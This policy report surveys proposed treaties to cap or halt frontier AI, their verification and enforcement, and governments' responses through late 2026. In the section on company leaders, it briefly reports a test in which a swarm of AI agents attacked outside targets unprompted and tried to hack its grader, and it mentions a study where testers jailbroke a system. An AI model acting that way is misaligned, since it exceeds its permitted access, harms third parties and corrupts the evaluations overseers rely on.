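After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations in which states can decide by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, or hold their own conference, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Docherty, who worked on the cluster munition and nuclear treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

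The Assembly would have a clear advantage over the CCW because it includes every UN member. At the CCW talks in November, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because several non-members had been excluded. Russia would also lose its veto if negotiations moved to the Assembly. If the 98 states that the campaign counted in Geneva took part and agreed, they could easily adopt a text, and they could include the ban on targeting people that the experts left out.

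It is uncertain how many governments would join a separate process outside the CCW. Some support talks in the CCW because the United States is there, and allies that plan to fight alongside American forces might not accept rules that Washington rejects. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. A separate process would need a sponsor willing to disappoint them, as Canada was for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions.

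The larger drawback is that Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join. Campaigners would hope to stigmatise the weapons anyway, but this would be harder than it was with landmines, whose victims were so visible. Many armies also saw limited military value in mines, whereas they expect autonomy to become more useful as jamming cuts the radio links between drones and their operators.

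Ukraine would face the hardest choice about whether to join an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia. It supported a new protocol in Geneva while fighting a war in which both sides use AI-assisted drones. It is formally a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia never joined, and has used mines in that war despite its obligations. Joining an autonomous weapons treaty would again bind Ukraine to limits Russia had not accepted, with even less chance of verifying what Russian drones were doing.

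## Draft treaties to cap or halt frontier AI

Most outside drafts on AI would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap is a legal limit on the training compute of any one model. The drafters use compute as a rough measure of danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Inspectors can also look for the hardware, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make.

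The proposals differ widely on how much computation should trigger the rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared drafts published since 2023 and found starting thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some drafts would ban all AI development above a certain level, while others would allow it if the developer satisfied safety inspectors.

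### MIRI's agreement, article by article

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) to end in catastrophe if it is built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. Under Article I, a party must not develop superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. It must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop development elsewhere. Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

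Article III puts an executive council in charge. Its first members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, but either country can veto its decisions. Article XIV also lets the council amend the agreement by itself, so any other government that joined would accept in advance any amendments the United States and China later agreed on.

MIRI's researchers have also considered a broader structure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, all the parties would elect the other ten members, and most decisions would need only a majority. A council of two could act faster and would reflect who leads in AI, but smaller states would have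 more reason to join a treaty that gives them a vote.

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and may use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts, and the technical body can order a pause later. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

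Developers have already trained models above these limits. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train any of them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The definition of a training run leaves room for dispute over whether a series of small runs on the same model counts as a single run.

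Articles V to VII deal with chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that the government has declared. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location and type of every chip, and must then update the register at least every 90 days. They must give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners can keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and continuously check how operators use them. If the checks fail, the operator must switch the chips off.

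Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods of spreading one training run over many sites. The technical body would sort this research into work that it monitors and work that parties must ban. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations.

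A party that suspects a hidden data centre can request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the council approves, the government concerned must open the site within 24 hours, though no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Approval requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. In the version with 15 council members, a majority vote would be enough. Scher and colleagues also rely on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each country's intelligence services. These would help, but under the consensus rule the two governments best able to hide a large project could still block challenge inspections on their own territory.

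Enforcement is the most controversial part. Under Article XI, an accused government has five days to explain itself, after which the council can demand closer monitoring or call for sanctions. Article XII permits "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A party with credible evidence can act alone, against members or non-members, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Force must be proportionate, must be a last resort except in emergencies, and must end when the danger ends. The parties promise not to retaliate against one another for these actions, but countries outside the agreement are not bound by that promise.

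A party can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must destroy or hand over all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It remains subject to protective actions after that, so withdrawing would not free a government to build frontier AI.

### Looser drafts

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes a much shorter treaty with the same ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and a duty to regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP. It covers possession and use as well as development, and it has no exception for existing models. It would therefore have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months before Miotti published the treaty. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own agreement.

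The treaty also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that its operations did not count. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

Miotti left most verification to later talks, as the negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban did. Parties would report their own hardware and negotiate in good faith about an inspecting agency. Suspected violations would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The treaty would take effect after two ratifications, so two states without an AI industry could bring it into force. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a more realistic sequence. The United States and Britain would first cap training at home, and the first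 country with a working system would then draft the treaty.

Scholefield and colleagues proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test any model above it during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. The treaty has no fixed ban, but the Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield works, says governments would pause AI if the institutes found its risks unacceptable.

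This would burden developers less and might be easier for governments to accept, but it depends on tests that are not yet reliable. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help a novice build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they require a pause only if an institute determines that the risk is unacceptable. Their proposal doesn't make clear what an institute should do if it cannot tell. The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, since security rules may stop them from testing foreign models in depth.

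The campaign group PauseAI (2024) published an outline of a treaty rather than a legal text. The treaty would ban training any general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4 unless somebody could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or if its developer expected it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An international agency would approve large training runs and model releases. PauseAI wants every UN member to sign, but if the treaty could not take effect until all had signed, any small state could hold up the rest.

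| Provision | MIRI agreement | Miotti's treaty | Conditional treaty | PauseAI outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Pause if institutes find the risk unacceptable | Ban above GPT-4's level unless safety is guaranteed |
| Oversight below the ban | From 10²² FLOP | From 10²¹ FLOP | Above a threshold the institutes set | Agency approves large runs |
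| Who supervises | Technical body under the United States and China | Agency to be negotiated | National safety institutes | New international agency |
| Members needed | United States and China | Any two states | United States and China | All UN members |
| Limits on research | Yes | No | No | On publishing training methods and on better hardware |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 6 months | Not specified | Not specified |

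### What the thresholds would allow

Under the MIRI agreement, 16 H100s is the largest cluster that could stay outside inspection. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the owner keeps them 40% busy for a year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

At that rate the owner would need about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴, but only 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold at 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate two years for the ban and one week for the monitoring threshold, because they assume 50% use and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. The 8-bit assumption is safer, since a cheat would choose the faster format.

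Breaking the ban with one small cluster would therefore be slow. Ten clusters could do it in about ten weeks if the owner found a way to coordinate them over ordinary internet connections. The agreement treats clusters that share a job as one cluster and restricts research into this kind of distributed training.

Better training methods pose a more serious problem, because they let developers achieve the same result with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, then after *t* years it needs

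10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ.

If the compute requirement falls sixfold each year, it will reach 10²⁴ in about 2.6 years and 10²² in 5.1 years. At 10²², an owner could reproduce the result on 16 uninspected chips in one to three weeks. Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress a year, at which rate reaching 10²⁴ would take 4.2 years. Under either estimate, a fixed cap would keep today's most capable models out of reach for a few years, not decades.

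Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most recent language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. That equals roughly two years' progress at their assumed rate. Another such advance could weaken a cap with little warning. But a cap might slow the search for better methods, because researchers could run fewer large experiments.

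One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year, but after a year of sixfold progress the cap would already be six times weaker in practice. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately, for up to 30 days before the council had to approve. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection. If the trend continued, the rules would eventually have to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor and do not want anyone to monitor. That prospect is their main reason for restricting research.

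### Checking chips, training and research

Governments could start with existing tools. Satellites can pick out large data centres by their size, electrical substations and waste heat, and sales records show who bought the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s. At 700 watts per chip, a cluster that size draws 7 megawatts before cooling, while a cluster of 16 draws about 11 kilowatts and would be easy to miss.

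Article V gives parties 120 days to register every covered cluster. But in their own timetable, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100 chips to be registered by about day 100 and the smallest covered ones only in the second year. Parties would therefore probably miss the deadline for the smallest clusters, though these are the slowest to train on.

Finding chips does not show what they are used for, because developers use the same hardware to train new models and to run existing ones. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running models did, so inspectors could permit only slow connections. They could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Once inspectors know which building a cluster is in, these methods need little new technology, but they need inspectors on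 site.

Remote checks need more development. Engineers want to build mechanisms into chips that would report a chip's location, reveal what kind of work it does or shut it down. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that making these mechanisms secure against a government that secretly cheats would take two to five years, and they saw no significant progress in the year after the estimate appeared. Older chips would also need modification. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible form of verification and these mechanisms as the least, with inspections and remote sensing in between. However, customs records can only help to find chips.

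The most informative checks would also expose the most secrets. Under the MIRI agreement, developers show the technical body their training code and data, and must hand over copies of a model on request. Inspectors cannot remove storage devices, the body must log access to data, and no party gains access to another's model without the owner's permission. But the body must pass its reports, monitoring data and inspection results unfiltered to the American and Chinese governments, so both could learn a good deal about the methods of a French or Japanese company. In the version on the book's website, the agency shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation.

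Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspection of military and intelligence data centres, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but a secret data centre is also the best place to hide a forbidden training run.

Research is even harder to verify because it may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to track. They accept, however, that perhaps tens of millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method unnoticed. For such cases they rely on whistleblowers, to whom parties would offer protection and asylum. The model nuclear weapons convention includes the same idea.

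Nearly all these judgements come from people who want a treaty, and no government has tested the whole system. The estimates for large data centres are the most credible because the buildings are easy to spot. Those for small clusters and research deserve much less confidence.

### A coalition without universal membership

Scher and colleagues do not expect every country to join at the start, but they argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all the others because of the two countries' political influence and lead in AI. To hold back countries that stay out, they would first use export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and, as a last resort, protective actions. The chip supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone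 makes the machines that print them. Two or three firms dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need.

The coalition would therefore also need Taiwan and the Netherlands, and probably South Korea, where two of the main memory makers are based. Taiwan could not easily join as a state, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

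Smuggling makes it unrealistic to enforce the cap on countries outside the agreement through chip controls. By a rough calculation on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The coalition would have to keep each outside country to about a hundred chips, and even those would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in four months. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China despite American export controls.

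A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same 1,000 chips over three years, or 10,000 chips about four months. So a coalition could probably keep most outsiders from reaching the present frontier for a time, even if it could not hold them to the treaty's limit. But after 2.6 years of sixfold annual progress, 1,000 chips could produce the same result in 12 days. Outsiders could also build on existing models, many of which are free to download.

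The claim that a coalition can manage without universal membership is thus sound for a few years but weak for the decades MIRI has in mind. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country did.

The coalition would reward members by letting only them own large clusters or buy chips freely, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. As with the wildlife convention, such pressure would work best on countries that needed access to members'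 markets. It would matter less to a government that already had enough chips and wanted to build a powerful model for its own use.

### When the limits would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an AI agreement might end. None of the naval, nuclear, biological and environmental treaties in this survey set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early. An AI agreement also needs conditions for ending, since most of its supporters hope to permit powerful AI once it is safe.

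MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits when researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single project under international supervision. In Miotti's treaty, the new agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. It would also research such systems, so it would be judging its own work.

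Finke compared possible conditions for lifting limits on AI by whether they reflect the risk, whether parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor guide to safety. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety because the limits might explain it, and anyone who wanted to prolong the limits could stage an accident. Progress in safety research reflects the risk best, but governments would struggle to agree on how much is enough.

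One of Finke's examples of the difficulty is a study by Zou and colleagues (2025), in which invited testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases. After 3,000 hours in total, no tester had succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

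Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments would not have to set the conditions now, when experts cannot say what they should be, but a party that wanted the limits to lapse could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough, which would solve this problem if the group excluded the party that wanted the limits to lapse.

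Finke would also let a party withdraw on four months' notice, a third of the notice MIRI requires. The figure is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that if an outsider began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. This assumes that members cannot stop the outsider or force one another to comply. Short notice might persuade a nervous government to join, but the others would have little time to respond if it left to start a race. MIRI's exit terms, which include giving up the best chips, would slow such a race much more, but few governments would readily agree to them.

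### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that the danger justifies limits that would delay useful AI, hurt the companies that make chips and models, and give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. That argument holds if the figure is right, but the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at everything, so most gave a lower figure. A government that thought the risk was 1% might still want limits, but probably not ones that lasted decades.

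Another objection is that governments should wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because it is much harder to stop people from running a model that already exists. They judged in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so controls on training would be enough. That judgment may be out of date, because AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. If that continues, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more intrusive.

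Some AI companies hope instead to use AI for most of the safety research. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy. Neither side can prove its case yet, but research might speed up, which is a good reason to prefer a renewable fixed term to an agreement without an end date.

Restricting research and putting researchers under surveillance also alarm people who worry about authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think uncontrolled development is worse, since whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. This is a fair comparison if superintelligence is near. Safeguards are still needed, though, and the draft places few on the council, because no court or assembly of members could overrule the council's two governments.

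The provision for military strikes could itself start a war. Scher and colleagues say states would act against a threatening AI project anyway, and written rules would make their actions more predictable. They base the right to strike on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Deterrence would also be least credible against a nuclear-armed state. The other three proposals contain no such provision, which makes them easier to sign but gives member states less to threaten a determined violator with.

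The most immediate obstacle is that the leading countries may refuse to give up their advantage. A reader who raised this under the Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the conditional treaty compared it to the long struggle to get large polluters to cut carbon emissions. MIRI accepts that the political will is lacking, but notes that it can appear suddenly after a crisis or a shift in public opinion. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open direct lines between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits only after these steps, and would test verification methods together during the negotiations. Neither government would have to believe MIRI's forecast of extinction to take the early steps, which could also make each less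 likely to misread the other's AI programme.

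## How governments have answered the AI proposals

By early December 2026, no government had publicly proposed any of the draft AI treaties, or a recognisable version of one, to other states. Governments issued a series of declarations on frontier AI that autumn, and some of the language is close to that of the drafts. But other events could explain the declarations at least as well as the drafts could. AI systems had broken into outside computers over the summer, and the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slowdown days before the first declaration.

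### Campaigns for a halt

Andrea Miotti, who wrote one of the draft treaties, runs ControlAI, a campaign group that has worked mainly through national legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to sign a statement. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the campaign. They had asked their own government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not for Miotti's treaty, and they could sign without having a view on compute caps.

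The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letters on autonomous weapons, published a broader appeal in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The appeal was a single sentence and did not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill, which has not become law, targeted hardware, as the draft treaties do. But companies could still have trained models in existing data centres and in other countries.

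### What the company leaders committed to

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They argued that no company or country could safely slow down alone, and that the technical and political means for a joint slowdown did not yet exist. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

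Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident during a test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets without being asked to, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

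His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access, like that of an employee, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

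Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei proposed the other two, which depended on rival companies and governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the outline of the plan set no speed limit.

The other companies promised less. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so in social media posts (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Such a post does not commit a company to delaying any particular model. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but named competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as the obstacles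 to doing it together.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The main provision of the MIRI and Miotti drafts is to stop or pause AI development. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called this "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

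### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Leaders published the Call on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay and at the start of the UN General Assembly's yearly meeting. Reports differ on how many countries supported it. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a count of 21 countries the next day, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 22. The Call stayed open to other leaders, so one or two may have joined. The higher figures may also count Finland twice or include the Commission.

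The supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted the absence of Britain, France, Japan and India, as well as the United States and China. The Netherlands signed, but Taiwan and South Korea, which a coalition to control chips would also most need, did not.

The leaders asked companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who had enough access to judge the risks. Only governments can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws. They also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.

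The third request comes closest to a treaty. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This wording leaves governments a good deal of freedom. They could explore the idea for years without agreeing to negotiate. An institution that enables verification might only publish testing methods, since the Call does not mention inspectors. If a model crossed a threshold, states would meet, but its developer would not have to stop.

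The capability thresholds also differ from the compute caps in most of the drafts. They follow the danger more closely, but somebody can only test a model against them once it exists. The Call does not define any thresholds or say who would choose them.

Campaigners wanted much more. Two days after the Call, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to ban superintelligence without "waiting for another warning shot". Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but asked every country for licensing, legal liability for AI companies and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, beginning with recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to close their markets to companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. A single government could adopt these measures without a treaty, but a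 halt in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

### Paris and Manchester

France brought governments, companies and researchers together in Paris on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The other five had already joined the September Call, so France was the only new government. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with four research and civil society groups. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were not on the initial list, which remained open.

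The Paris declaration is more specific about testing than the September Call. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as well as loss of human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare models. In a second commitment, they agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

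The declaration leaves each government in charge of its own companies. If France and Canada set different standards, neither has to accept the other's. Shared test methods could still make a later treaty easier to verify, because governments cannot agree on a capability threshold until they measure capability the same way. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty depends on such methods more than the other drafts do, because it relies on national institutes to decide when a model is too dangerous.

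Britain wants an agreement among the G20 countries, whose meetings it will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, No 10's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
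- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The guardrails are mostly goals rather than obligations. An inspector could check whether a developer had reported an incident within a fixed time, but not whether AI "does what we want". The third guardrail could become a system of inspections if governments gave the experts a right of entry, but Burnham has not said whether they would. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish more detail on standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

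Burnham also warned that AI able to improve itself without human control would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". A similar fear is behind the MIRI agreement, which would restrict AI research. His guardrails would not ban such research or set a point at which a developer had to stop.

The G20's main attraction is that it includes the United States and China, which both stayed out of the September Call. But its leaders normally issue joint statements by consensus, and these are political commitments rather than treaties. The compact would therefore need American and Chinese approval from the start, and even then it would not be legally binding unless governments later turned it into law.

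### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December, AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that negotiations took about two months.

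Under the ten principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people must stay in control of it. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity, prudence and the environment. Like the draft treaties, the text was written outside government, but it is much less detailed and went straight to the companies without a sponsor state. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

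Ditchley's quick success is weak evidence that governments would accept an outside treaty. The king's invitation gave the talks prestige, and the broad principles required little of the companies, most of which had already accepted more specific commitments at the White House in September. The principles may still help British officials, who can now quote the companies' promises when they negotiate the Manchester Compact.

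### The United States and China

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre recounts. The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

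At home, Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train or deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
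2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. According to LaCasse, in December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to have safety teams and outside evaluators in place, and until 31 January 2027 for the internal controls and independent committees. It is not known what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

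The accord's title can mislead, because the accord does not restrict what campaigners call superintelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In American official texts, the term now covers AI in general, including systems far below human ability.

Trump objected to international governance but was willing to talk directly with China. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major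 breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not define the term.

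The clearest account of the guardrails concerns weapons, but it is ambiguous. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

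China has shown more interest than the United States in an international AI body. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with an emphasis on sharing the technology with poorer countries rather than capping or halting frontier AI. China has not publicly offered to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

The United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips for China just before the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The MIRI agreement also relies on chip controls, but the United States and China would apply them together against countries that did not join. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A compute cap would require both countries to stop competing for that lead.

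Two law professors dispute the assumption behind it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better when

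4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > ⅔.

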